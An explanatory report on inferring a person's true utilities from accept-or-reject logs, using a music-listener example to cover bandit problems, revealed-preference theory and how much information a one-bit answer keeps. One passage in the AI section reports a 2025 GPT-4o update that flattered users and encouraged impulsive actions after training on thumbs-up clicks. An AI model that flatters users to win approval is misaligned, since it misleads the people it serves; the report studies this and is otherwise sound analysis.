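# Learning a person's true utilities from accept and reject decisions

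## What does it mean to learn someone's values from what they accept and reject?

Learning a person's utilities from accept and reject decisions means inferring from a record of yes-or-no answers how good the things on offer are for the person who answered. Economists call a ranking inferred only from someone's choices a *revealed preference*, and theorists have found firm limits on what can be concluded from such a ranking. The problem also arises in machine learning, because music services, video platforms and AI assistants adjust to what people click, play or accept, and collect little else.

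For example, a music service might offer a listener one jazz, folk or techno piece at a time. The service logs each offer as "played" or "skipped". Only the listener knows how much she enjoyed what she played.

Real logs look much like this. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) uses about 11 million records from the streaming service Deezer. Each record holds a listener, a track, a time and a single bit, which is 1 if the track ran for at least 30 seconds and 0 for a skip. The Spotify logs released with *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) are a little more detailed and distinguish tracks that played very briefly, briefly, mostly or in full. On both services, a person who skips a track has often heard a few seconds of it first. In the example here, the listener instead sees which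 kind of music is coming and decides before she hears any of it.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) formulates the problem this way. At each step, the system recommends an option and the user accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, she experiences a reward, but the system observes only her decision. Each option is a type of item, which is why the example uses kinds of music rather than individual songs.

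### Utility, reward and estimate

The *true utility* of a kind of music is how good it is for the listener on average, whether or not she knows it yet. The *realised reward* is how good one particular piece turned out to be. It varies around the true utility, since there is dull jazz and there is splendid techno. Her *current estimate* is what she believes a kind is worth at the moment she decides. (In symbols, option $i$ has true utility $\mu_i$, a reward $r_{i,t}$ if she accepts it at time $t$, and an estimate $\hat\mu_{i,t}$.)

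An invented example shows how far a listener's estimates can be from her true utilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, her true utilities are 7 for jazz, 6 for folk and 3 for techno, but she doesn't know this. She starts with guesses of 5, 6 and 5, and plays anything she expects to be worth at least 5. Once she has heard some music in a genre, she replaces her guess with the average utility of what she has heard.

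| Round | Offer | True utility | Estimate before | Decision | Realised reward | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jazz | 7 | 5 | played | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | folk | 6 | 6 | played | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | techno | 3 | 5 | played | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | jazz | 7 | 3 | skipped | none | 3 |

After four rounds, her estimates rank techno first, folk second and jazz last, the reverse of the true order, because she heard one dull jazz piece and one very good techno track. The service has even less information, since it sees only three plays followed by a skip. An analyst who assumed that log reflected her true tastes would also rank jazz last.

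Four rounds is very few, and the cut-off at 5 makes this listener hasty. How long she should keep trying things before she gives up on one is a well-studied question, and most of this field's vocabulary comes from it.

### The bandit problem

The listener herself faces a *bandit problem*, in which she chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards she can learn only by trying them. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently, so the options are called "arms". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the central difficulty as a trade-off between exploring (trying arms to gain information) and exploiting (taking the arm that looks best so far). Someone who always picks the first arm never finds out whether the second is better.

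There are two common ways to score a strategy. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best option. Researchers compute it from true utilities, so luck in individual rewards doesn't affect it. Over her first three rounds, the listener's regret is 0 for jazz, 1 for folk and 4 for techno, 5 in all, even though she enjoyed the techno track most. In *best-arm identification*, the goal is to identify the best option in as few trials as possible, with at most a chosen probability δ of error, and losses along the way don't count. With δ = 0.05, a procedure may name the wrong kind of music at most 5% of the time.

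To know when to stop, such a procedure needs a measure of how far an average can be trusted. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that is meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Suppose the listener's rewards scatter around the true utility with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 95% interval around the average of $n$ pieces then reaches about $4/\sqrt{n}$ points to either side: 2 points after 4 pieces, 1 point after 16. Say she has heard 16 pieces of each kind and the averages happen to sit at the true utilities. Her intervals are 6 to 8 for jazz, 5 to 7 for folk and 2 to 4 for techno. Techno is out of the running. Folk is not, and she would need more than 64 pieces of each kind before the intervals for jazz and folk came apart. (Actual algorithms use wider intervals, because they check many of them many times.)

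The listener in Yao and colleagues' model decides with intervals like these. She rejects an offer only if some other option's interval lies entirely above the offer's, so at this point she would skip techno and keep playing both jazz and folk. Yao and colleagues treat her rejections as more informative than her acceptances, because a skip is a considered judgment, while a play may mean only that she hasn't ruled the option out yet. The hasty listener in the table also has plays and skips in her log, but they mean quite different things.

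An ordinary bandit algorithm receives the reward of whatever it chose. The music service does not, but some definitions of the reward hide this. In Slivkins's list of applications, the reward in a medical trial is the patient's health outcome, while the reward for a recommender system is "1 if follows recommendation". Treating acceptance as the reward suits a service whose goal is plays. If the goal is to find out which music is good for the listener, this reward is inadequate because it doesn't distinguish rounds 1 and 3 of the table, which both score 1.

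*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines the *inverse bandit problem* as inferring the rewards in a bandit problem, without seeing them, from the sequence of choices made by someone who is still learning what the options are worth. This report calls such a person a *learning user*.

### What the log leaves out

A log of plays and skips falls short of the listener's true utilities in three ways.

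Each answer is one bit, so it doesn't show how much the listener values a piece. She played pieces that she went on to enjoy at 3, 7 and 8, and the log records all three the same way. A single answer gives at most what economists call *ordinal* information, which shows which of two things is better, and not *cardinal* information, which also shows by how much. Even if the service knows that she ranks jazz above folk, it doesn't know whether the gap is 1 point or 5. It needs to know the size of the gap to decide whether jazz is worth interrupting a pleasant folk evening for.

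**Knowledge.** Each answer reflects her current estimate of the utility, which may be wrong. In round 4 she skipped the best music on offer because she had heard one piece and believed, from that, that the music was worth 3. Chan and colleagues describe someone reorganising a desk who tries several layouts to see what works. A robot that takes each layout as a sign of what the person likes will infer the wrong preferences, since some of those layouts were experiments.

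**Experience.** A rejected option yields no reward, so the listener learns nothing new about jazz by skipping it in round 4. The service can infer something about her opinion of jazz, but not how rewarding the track would have been. As a result, experience tends to correct her overestimates but not her underestimates. She overrates techno at 8, but if the next two tracks are worth 3 and 2, her average drops to 5.5 and then to about 4.3, and she stops playing it. She underrates jazz at 3, and her estimate stays there as long as she keeps skipping it. The log therefore gathers much more evidence about the rewards of genres she overrates than of those she underrates.

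These two problems have different solutions. A listener who had heard a thousand pieces of every kind would know her own tastes, but her log would still not record how much she enjoyed each one. A meter that measured her enjoyment of every piece she played would supply that information, but it would have no reading for the jazz she skipped in round 4. More offers help with the gap in her knowledge only while she keeps accepting, and even then the service can need far more offers than it would if it could observe the rewards.

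All of this treats the true utility as fixed, which makes the problem easier, though still hard. Real tastes change. Sguerra and colleagues cite earlier findings that interest in a newly released song tends to start low, rise over several hearings and then fall as people tire of it. A low play count can therefore mean that someone dislikes a song or has not warmed to it yet.

### Why nobody reports the reward

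Yao and colleagues argue that the listener won't take the trouble to tell the service her rewards, even though both want to find the best music for her. They cite the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb that about 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% produce most of the content. They also cite "Lazy User Theory", which holds that people tend to pick whatever meets their needs with the least effort. Rating music is extra work for the listener, whereas she would play and click on songs anyway.

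Kuaishou, a large Chinese platform for short videos and live streams, gets questionnaire answers for very few views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, since questions interrupt people, and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore gets an answer. The rate is higher for live streams. *KuaiLive-M3* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live-stream dataset from the platform that covers 21,938 users over four weeks in March 2026. It contains 35.8 million plays and 25,403 questionnaire responses, or roughly one response for every 1,400 plays.

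Even these answers are coarser than a reward. In the video questionnaire, people answer "Are you satisfied with this video?" with "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or got halfway through, so it gives no information about videos that people skipped immediately. In the music example, it would cover rounds 1 to 3 but not round 4.

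Behaviour has some value as a substitute for the answers. Li and colleagues compared the two and found that people had engaged less than their own average with videos they marked "dissatisfied", and more than average with those they marked "satisfied". They still call clicks and watch time indirect proxies that are noisy and sometimes biased, but these proxies are available for every view.

### Why it matters for AI systems

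Much of the research on making AI systems serve human values rests on data of this kind. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% never define or describe values. They built the sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models on human feedback or closely related topics, so the figures describe that tradition better than they describe the whole field. Widely used chatbots come from that tradition. Its data typically record a choice between two responses rather than a yes or no to a single offer, but neither kind of data shows how strongly the person prefers one option to the other.

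Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that researchers need to separate behaviour, preference and value. Clicks and views are behaviour. People's preferences may differ between a quick reaction and a considered judgement, and their values can change with what a platform shows them. Her paper offers an argument and a research agenda, not an experiment, but the distinction applies directly to systems that companies now train on what users accept.

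The programming tool Cursor has one of the purest examples. Its Tab model suggests the next edit to a piece of code, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train it on the resulting stream of decisions, from a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

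$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to speak up when $p$ exceeds 25% and to stay quiet otherwise. The two numbers look like sizes, but they do not measure how much a suggestion helped anyone. The engineers chose them to set the threshold. (The production version also takes account of how large a suggestion is, which is not the same as how useful it is.) The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher. That is probably a real improvement for people who dislike interruptions, though neither figure measures whether the accepted code was any good.

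For code completion, the gap between acceptance and value may be small because programmers soon notice a bad line. In conversation it can be wider. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is weaker evidence against one-bit feedback than people sometimes claim. The decision to launch illustrates the gap between acceptance and value more clearly. Some expert testers had said beforehand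 that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after the release.

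## What does revealed-preference theory allow an observer to infer from yes-or-no choices?

Economists faced a version of this problem long before recommender systems existed. They could see what people bought, but not how much good it did them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases alone. Most economists thought utility could not be measured, and *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that Samuelson wanted to eliminate the concept from economics. But the best-known result of the research he started is a way to construct a utility function from a list of purchases.

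### From Samuelson to Afriat

In revealed-preference theory, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's *weak axiom* is that she then never buys the second basket when she could afford the first.

It is easy to break. In May, jazz concerts cost 20 and folk concerts cost 10, and the listener from the earlier example spends 60 on three jazz tickets. In June the prices swap, and she spends 60 on three folk tickets. She could have had June's basket in May for 30, and May's basket in June for 30, so she has revealed a preference for each over the other. No fixed ranking explains that. (Perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of a good band. That would explain her purchases by what she believes, and the axiom leaves beliefs out.)

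The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it can miss a circle of preferences among three or more. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which rules out such circles. If a person's purchases rank A above B, B above C and so on down a chain, no purchase may rank the last basket above the first. Purchases that pass this test obey every restriction that ordinary utility theory places on demand. In 1966 Marcel Richter showed that, even without prices, choices from any collection of menus fit a consistent ranking if they contain no such circle. The *generalised axiom* allows for ties. Someone who likes A and C equally may buy either, so a chain from A down to C becomes a contradiction only if she bought C when A would have cost strictly less.

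Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 covers any finite list of purchases at known prices. The list satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the buyer could afford. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra units don't become more valuable as they pile up.) To find such a function, the analyst looks for a utility level $u_i$ for each basket $x_i$, and a positive weight $\lambda_i$, such that

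$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j) \quad \text{for every pair } i, j,$$

where $p_j$ stands for the prices on occasion $j$. The product on the right is the extra amount that basket $i$ would have cost on that occasion. If basket $i$ would have cost less than what she bought, the right-hand side is negative, and basket $i$ has to be worse.

The theorem guarantees that some utility function explains a consistent set of purchases, but an observer may still be unable to tell which basket the buyer prefers. Suppose the listener instead buys one jazz and four folk tickets in May, then four jazz and one folk in June. Each basket costs 60 in the month she buys it and would have cost 90 in the other, so her choices don't contradict each other. If both weights are 1, the inequalities require only that the two utilities lie within 30 of each other. May's basket could be worth 0 and June's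 20, or the other way round, or they could be equal.

Purchases at known prices are fairly rich data, because each one implies that the buyer preferred the chosen basket to every other basket they could have afforded. A yes to a single offer implies only that the person preferred accepting it to declining it.

### Five offers and one alternative

Revealed-preference theory can apply to a music service's log even though the log contains no prices. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) proved a version of Afriat's theorem for choices outside ordinary shopping, such as choices among lotteries or among plans for consumption over time. An accept or reject decision is a choice between the offer and whatever the person would have had otherwise. As Bernheim points out, if someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom, she has revealed a strict preference for x over y exactly when she picks x and not y from the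 two. Accepting an offer therefore shows that she prefers it to the alternative, and rejecting it shows the reverse.

Assume for now that the listener knows her own tastes, and that a familiar radio station, worth 5 to her, comes back on whenever she skips. The service offers her jazz (7), folk (6) and techno (3), as before, along with two new genres, blues (9) and opera (1). She accepts blues, jazz and folk, and rejects techno and opera.

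The log now has two groups, one above the radio and one below it, with no ranking within either. Five genres make ten pairs, and the log determines the order of six, since each of the three accepted genres ranks above each of the two rejected ones. Even these six rankings are inferred: she never chose between folk and techno, but the service concludes that she prefers folk because she chose folk over the radio and the radio over techno. This assumes that her preferences are transitive. Of the 120 possible orderings of five genres, 12 fit the log (3! × 2!), and repeating the same offers would not reduce that number.

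If she accepts $k$ of $n$ options, an observer can use the log to rank $k(n-k)$ pairs. With 100 genres, that is at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, when she accepts half. If she accepts everything, the observer can't rank any pairs. A service that gets very good at offering only what she will accept therefore stops learning how she ranks those options.

To rank jazz against folk, the service has to change the alternative, for example by offering jazz while folk is playing.

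### When nobody recorded the alternative

The radio station example makes this inference look too easy, because an observer may not know the person's alternatives. The Deezer records described earlier, for example, don't show what else the person could have been doing.

If the alternative is unknown but stays the same, the options a listener accepts still rank above those she rejects. But the service can't tell how good the accepted options are. A listener who accepts folk might prefer it to her favourite station, or only to silence in a dull waiting room. Nor can the service compare how much two listeners who both accept folk value it, because one of them may have had a much better alternative.

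If the alternative also changes from one offer to the next, the groups go too. Say that on Monday the listener has nothing else to listen to, which is worth 0, and she accepts folk. On Tuesday she is in the middle of a blues record worth 9, and she turns down jazz. The log has folk among the accepted genres and jazz among the rejected, though she likes jazz better. Writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for what the alternatives were worth on the two days, the log shows

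$$u(\text{folk}) \ge a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad u(\text{jazz}) \le a_2 .$$

An observer can infer that folk is at least as good as jazz only if $a_1$ is at least as large as $a_2$. Here $a_1$ is 0 and $a_2$ is 9, so the observer can infer nothing.

A changing alternative is a problem only when the service can't observe it. If the service had recorded that she refused jazz in favour of blues, it could have inferred that she prefers blues to jazz, which no number of offers against the radio could show.

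### Many utility functions for one log

Go back to the easy case, with the radio always in the background. The table gives three sets of utilities for the same listener.

| Music | Decision | True utility | Stretched | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blues | accepted | 9 | 71 | 6 |
| jazz | accepted | 7 | 70 | 7 |
| folk | accepted | 6 | 51 | 9 |
| radio | the alternative | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| techno | rejected | 3 | 2 | 1 |
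| opera | rejected | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three columns produce the same five decisions. In the first, blues scores 2 points more than jazz, and jazz scores 1 more than folk. In the stretched column, those gaps are 1 and 19. In the reshuffled column, folk is her favourite.

Better choice data would eliminate the reshuffled column, because a listener who chose directly between folk and blues would pick blues. The stretched column would survive. It comes from the true utilities by an increasing transformation, meaning one that changes the numbers but keeps their order, and for any such transformation $f$,

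$$f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) > u(y).$$

Both columns therefore predict the same choice between any two sure things. This is why economists call the utility in these theorems ordinal, and why an observer needs other evidence, such as prices or gambles, to infer the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

### Why a good fit proves little

If each option appears once against a fixed alternative, some utility function fits any log of decisions, so finding one that reproduces every decision should give an analyst little reassurance. One such function assigns 1 to every accepted option, 0 to the alternative and −1 to every rejected option. With five genres as the options, for example, there are 32 possible logs, and a utility function fits each of them, even if the person made every choice by tossing a coin.

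Direct choices between genres are a much harder test of consistency. Five genres form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only 120 of those contain no cycles. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass about 12% of the time, so passing is some evidence that a listener's choices follow a ranking.

With single offers, the theory can fail only if a person answers the same offer differently on different days. Even then, the theory survives if the person is indifferent or the analyst has described the options too coarsely. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices look inconsistent until the analyst distinguishes coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. This distinction is sensible, but each one the analyst adds makes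 the theory harder to contradict.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, among the strictest defenders of revealed preference, hold that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". The economics blog post Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes this from their essay of that name. By their standard, the claim that our listener maximises a utility function has no content if the only evidence is one offer of each genre. A model that correctly predicts her answers to later offers has done better, since it might have been wrong, but it has predicted only whether she ranks each offer above or below the radio.

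### The objection from belief

So far the listener has known what everything is worth to her. The best-known philosophical objection to revealed preference begins when that assumption goes. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that economists can't read preferences off behaviour without some view of why people behave as they do, since someone may, for instance, follow a social rule against her own ranking. Daniel Hausman put the weight on belief. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

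1. People choose what they believe to be the best option open to them, so a choice depends on a belief as well as a preference.
2. Different combinations of preference and belief can lead to the same choice.
3. The observer sees only the choice.
4. The observer therefore can't work out the preference without also knowing what the person believed.

Beck illustrates the argument with Sam, another of Thoma's characters, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. Sam would have done the same if he had liked wasabi and known what it was. An observer who concluded that he prefers wasabi would also make bad predictions about his next meal, so the mistake matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour.

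The same difficulty arises in much larger data sets. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) reviews economic research that starts from the fact that ordinary choice data don't separate utilities from perceptions. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. In the standard equation, an asset's price is the expected value of a product, $p = E[mx]$, where $m$ depends on investors' utility and $x$ on what they expect to receive. When prices swing too much, some economists blame changes in investors' willingness to bear risk and others blame irrational expectations. No amount of price data can settle the disagreement, because the price reflects only the product.

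In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and says that economists should abandon it. He argues that they were right to want testable theories but wrong to think that this required them to avoid all mention of subjective states. He does not object to what economists do in practice. In a later chapter, *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that they already treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, and that some of them misdescribe their own work.

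The third premise is true of an accept and reject log, and Sam's case establishes the second. The first may overstate what an observer can infer. Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices would not reveal preferences even if the observer knew the person's beliefs, because preference and belief together are not sufficient for a choice. Sen's point about social rules is consistent with this argument. For example, a listener may skip opera because her flatmate is asleep. If Berneman is right, the log is weaker evidence of preferences than Hausman thought.

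### What the defenders reply

Gul and Pesendorfer reject the idea that preferences exist separately from choices. In a line that Hausman quotes, they write that the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. On this view, Sam has no hidden preference that the spoonful could misrepresent. Gul and Pesendorfer also argue, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, that a theory inspired by evidence other than choices either predicts some new behaviour, which choices can test, or adds nothing. A 2006 Econlib post criticizes their essay but accepts as sensible its starting point that if two fields study entirely different things, results in one can't refute the other.

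That justifies using economics to summarise and predict choices, but it doesn't help a music service that wants to know which music is good for the listener. If "prefers" simply means "chooses", the log is a perfect record of her preferences, but inferring her true utilities from it still needs an argument. Bernheim and his co-author Antonio Rangel offer one kind of argument by defining welfare directly in terms of what people choose, not some underlying well-being. By itself, though, that definition would count Sam's spoonful in favour of wasabi, which seems wrong to me.

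Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, reaches a stronger position by conceding that an analyst needs to know some of a person's beliefs, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, Thoma proposes two conditions. The description of an option should agree with what the person believes about it and its consequences, and it should include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it to be present or absent. On this account, Sam chose "a spoonful of what looks like avocado cream", and we can say that he preferred it while still treating preferences as patterns in choice.

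Beck objects to the condition about features. The obvious reason to include only the features that would change a choice is that the person cares about them, but an analyst who selects features for that reason is already using information about the person's motives. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023), which answers a different critic, suggests how she might respond. Analysts should describe options at whatever level of detail captures the pattern of choices they are interested in, and only then ask which mental states explain the pattern. This order is reasonable, but it leaves the whole problem of learning a person's true utilities to the second step.

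### A listener who misjudges jazz

Round 4 of the earlier example, in which the listener skipped jazz because she put it at 3 instead of 7, has the same structure as Sam's spoonful. With the radio at 5 as the alternative, what her decision shows is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{jazz}} < 5,$$

and an observer can replace the estimate $\hat\mu_{\text{jazz}}$ with the true utility $\mu_{\text{jazz}}$ only by assuming that she is right about jazz. She isn't.

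Sam is wrong about what is on the spoon, while the listener knows the offer is jazz but is wrong about how much she would enjoy it. Her mistake still falls under Thoma's conditions, which cover beliefs about consequences, because her enjoyment would be a consequence of playing the music. A defender of revealed preference might instead call it a preference she happens to have at the moment. Under Thoma's proposal, the listener turned down "music that I expect to be worth 3", which describes the choice correctly but does not determine the value of jazz.

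The axioms of revealed preference test whether choices are consistent with one another, so they can't detect a false belief behind those choices. If a listener skips jazz every day for ten years because of a false belief about it, her choices are consistent, and a utility function that ranks jazz below the radio fits all of them.

Her learning, however, can make her look inconsistent. She played jazz in round 1 and skipped it in round 4, with the same radio station as the alternative, because her estimate of how much she likes jazz had dropped in between. An analyst who assumes that her utilities are fixed and that she knows them has to attribute the change to indifference or a mistake. Dismissing it as noise discards the only evidence in the log that she is still learning what she likes.

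## How much does a yes or no leave out when the person already knows their values?

The listener from the earlier example knows her own tastes (9 for blues, 7 for jazz, 6 for folk, 3 for techno and 1 for opera) and hears the radio, worth 5, whenever she skips an offer. If she acted on exactly those numbers, she would always give the same answer to the same offer, but real people are less consistent. Folk may seem worth 4.8 to her on a tired evening and 7 on a good one, so she sometimes skips music she likes better than the radio.

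A simple model adds random noise to the true utility, so that an offer seems at the moment of decision to be worth

$$x = \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. She accepts if $x$ is above a threshold $a$, which is the value of the alternative. The chance that she accepts is then

$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - a}{\sigma},$$

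where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The number $z$ is the distance between the offer and the alternative, in units of noise.

If $\sigma$ is 1, folk has $z = 1$ and she plays it 84% of the time. A service that knows $a$ and $\sigma$ can work out $z$ from how often she plays folk. If she plays it 84 times in 100 offers, $z \approx 0.99$, which gives a utility of about 5.99. The service can therefore use repeated yes-or-no answers to estimate how much she likes something, not just whether she prefers it to the radio, though less precisely than from direct reports.

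### The information in one decision

Statisticians measure this precision with *Fisher information*, the average squared slope of an observation's log-probability as the unknown quantity changes. The information is high if a small change in $\mu$ makes the observations noticeably more or less likely. With many independent observations, the best estimate has a variance of about 1 divided by the total information, so an observer who gets half as much information per observation needs twice as many observations to reach the same precision.

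If the listener reported $x$ each time, every report would carry information $1/\sigma^2$. For a yes or no, write $\varphi(z)$ for the height of the bell curve at $z$. The log-probability has slope $\varphi(z)/(\sigma p)$ after a yes and $-\varphi(z)/(\sigma(1-p))$ after a no. Squaring the two slopes and weighting them by how often each answer occurs gives

$$p\left(\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma p}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma (1-p)}\right)^2 = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\, p(1-p)}.$$

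Dividing by $1/\sigma^2$ leaves the share of the information that survives when the service sees only the decision:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}.$$

Greenwood, Müller and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Analysis of Stochastic Resonance in a Thresholded Detector*, give the same ratio for a device that registers only whether a noisy signal crosses a threshold. Such a device is also the simplest model of a neuron. For the listener, with the radio at 5 and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio works out as follows.

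| True utility | Distance $z$ | Offers accepted | Information kept | Decisions equal to 100 direct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (same as the radio) | 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 6 (folk) | 1 | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 7 (jazz) | 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
| 8 | 3 | 99.87% | 1.5% | 6,863 |
| 9 (blues) | 4 | 99.997% | 0.06% | about 177,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so the service does as badly on techno as on jazz, and as badly on opera as on blues. It learns most about music she likes about as much as the radio, and almost nothing about how much she loves her favourite.

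These figures are for large samples, and small samples can be worse. If the service makes 100 offers of something worth 8, she has an 87% chance of accepting them all. If she does, the backwards calculation gives an infinite utility, and the service can reasonably conclude only that she values the music well above the radio.

Greenwood and colleagues also work out what happens if the observer sees the size of the signal whenever it crosses the threshold. The listener would then report how much each piece seemed worth, but only for pieces she accepts. By their formula, the share of information about jazz rises from 13% to over 99%. Techno is as far below the radio as jazz is above it, and its share rises only from 13.1% to 13.4%, because she so rarely accepts any.

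A better option is to move the threshold. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) proves that with normal noise and one bit per observation, no method can achieve a variance below $\pi/2$ times that of direct reports in large samples, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. This limit corresponds to the 64% in the top row of the table. The paper also shows that changing the threshold once is enough to reach it. The observer uses a first batch of answers to estimate the value roughly, then sets the threshold at that estimate for all the remaining questions. To learn the value of jazz, the service should compare it with an alternative worth about 7 instead of with the radio.

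The 64% figure depends on the shape of the noise. Kipnis and Duchi's limit is the precision of the sample median, which is a worse estimator than the average when the noise is normal. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median is the best estimator, so a well-placed yes-or-no question loses no precision in large samples.

### Why inconsistency helps

A perfectly consistent listener is harder to learn from than a less consistent one. With no noise in her choices, she accepts folk every time, and she would do the same if it were worth 5.1 or 500 to her. A thousand more offers would add no information unless the service could also measure how long she hesitates. When a less consistent listener occasionally skips folk, the skip shows that the choice was close.

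Too much noise also makes the estimate worse. Greenwood and colleagues calculate that the best noise level for a one-bit observer is 0.635 times the distance to the threshold. Folk is 1 point above the radio, so the best level is $\sigma = 0.635$, and the standard error after 100 offers would be about 0.13 points. With $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.15, and with $\sigma = 3$ it is 0.38. With $\sigma = 0.25$ she would almost certainly accept all 100 offers. For an observer who saw $x$ directly, less noise would always be better.

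Physicists call this effect *stochastic resonance*. The name comes from a 1981 model of the ice ages, in which random fluctuations helped a weak, regular change in the Earth's orbit push the climate from one state to another. Engineers sometimes add noise on purpose. *A Multiscale Approach for Enhancing Weak Signal Detection* (2025) considers a constant signal that goes undetected because it lies between two thresholds, and estimates it from how often added noise pushes it past either one. When there is too little noise for that, *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (2018) suggests giving an interval instead of a single number. For the consistent listener, the interval for folk is "anything above 5".

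A music service can vary the alternative it offers, even though it can't add noise to a listener's tastes. If she picks folk over stations worth 4 and 5 to her but turns it down for stations worth 6.5 and 8, then folk is worth between 5 and 6.5. This works even if she never makes a mistake, but the service must know what each alternative is worth to her. *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2016) examines a radio receiver that must estimate its own threshold as well as the signal, and finds that this can add a significant loss when the signal is moderately strong.

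### Why the scale is missing

So far $\sigma$ has been known to be 1. If it is unknown, an acceptance rate of 84% shows only that $(\mu - a)/\sigma$ is 1. Folk could be 1 point better than the radio with noise of 1, or 3 points better with noise of 3. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the decisions carry no information about the noise, because she would accept half the time whatever its size. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) makes the same point about physical measurements, where a threshold centred on the true value keeps 64% of the information about location and none about width.

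The ratios between gaps can still be recovered if the noise is the same for every genre. A $z$ of 1 for folk and 2 for jazz then means that jazz beats the radio by twice as much as folk does, which is more information than a ranking gives. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, include random choice of this kind among the ways the philosopher Patrick Suppes derived cardinal utilities from choices.

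However, these ratios depend on assumptions that are hard to check from the log. An analyst who assumed logistic noise, which looks much like normal noise but has heavier tails, would conclude from the same acceptance rates that jazz is 2.25 times as far above the radio as folk, and blues 6.2 times as far instead of 4. Unequal noise is a more serious problem because it can change the order of the genres. If the listener's response to jazz varies a lot with her mood, with a standard deviation of 3, she accepts 75% of jazz offers and 84% of folk offers, although she likes jazz better. A service that ranked genres by acceptance rate would then put folk above jazz.

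Greenwood and colleagues suggest using a second detector with a different threshold to learn about the noise. For example, the listener might choose folk over the radio 84% of the time, and over a second station worth 6.5 only 31% of the time. Then

$$\frac{\mu - 5}{\sigma} \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\mu - 6.5}{\sigma} \approx -0.5,$$

which gives $\sigma \approx 1$ and $\mu \approx 6$. This works only because the service already knows that the two stations are 1.5 points apart. The unit has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is money.

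### Asking with prices

Suppose a ticket to a blues concert is worth 63 to a listener, and the seller knows only that its value to her is between 0 and 100. The seller asks whether she would pay 50, and she says yes. She says no to 75, yes to 62.50, and no to 68.75, 65.63, 64.06 and 63.28. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven answers its width is $100/2^7$, or about 0.78. If the seller had asked her all seven times whether she would pay 50, he would know only that the ticket was worth more than 50 to her.

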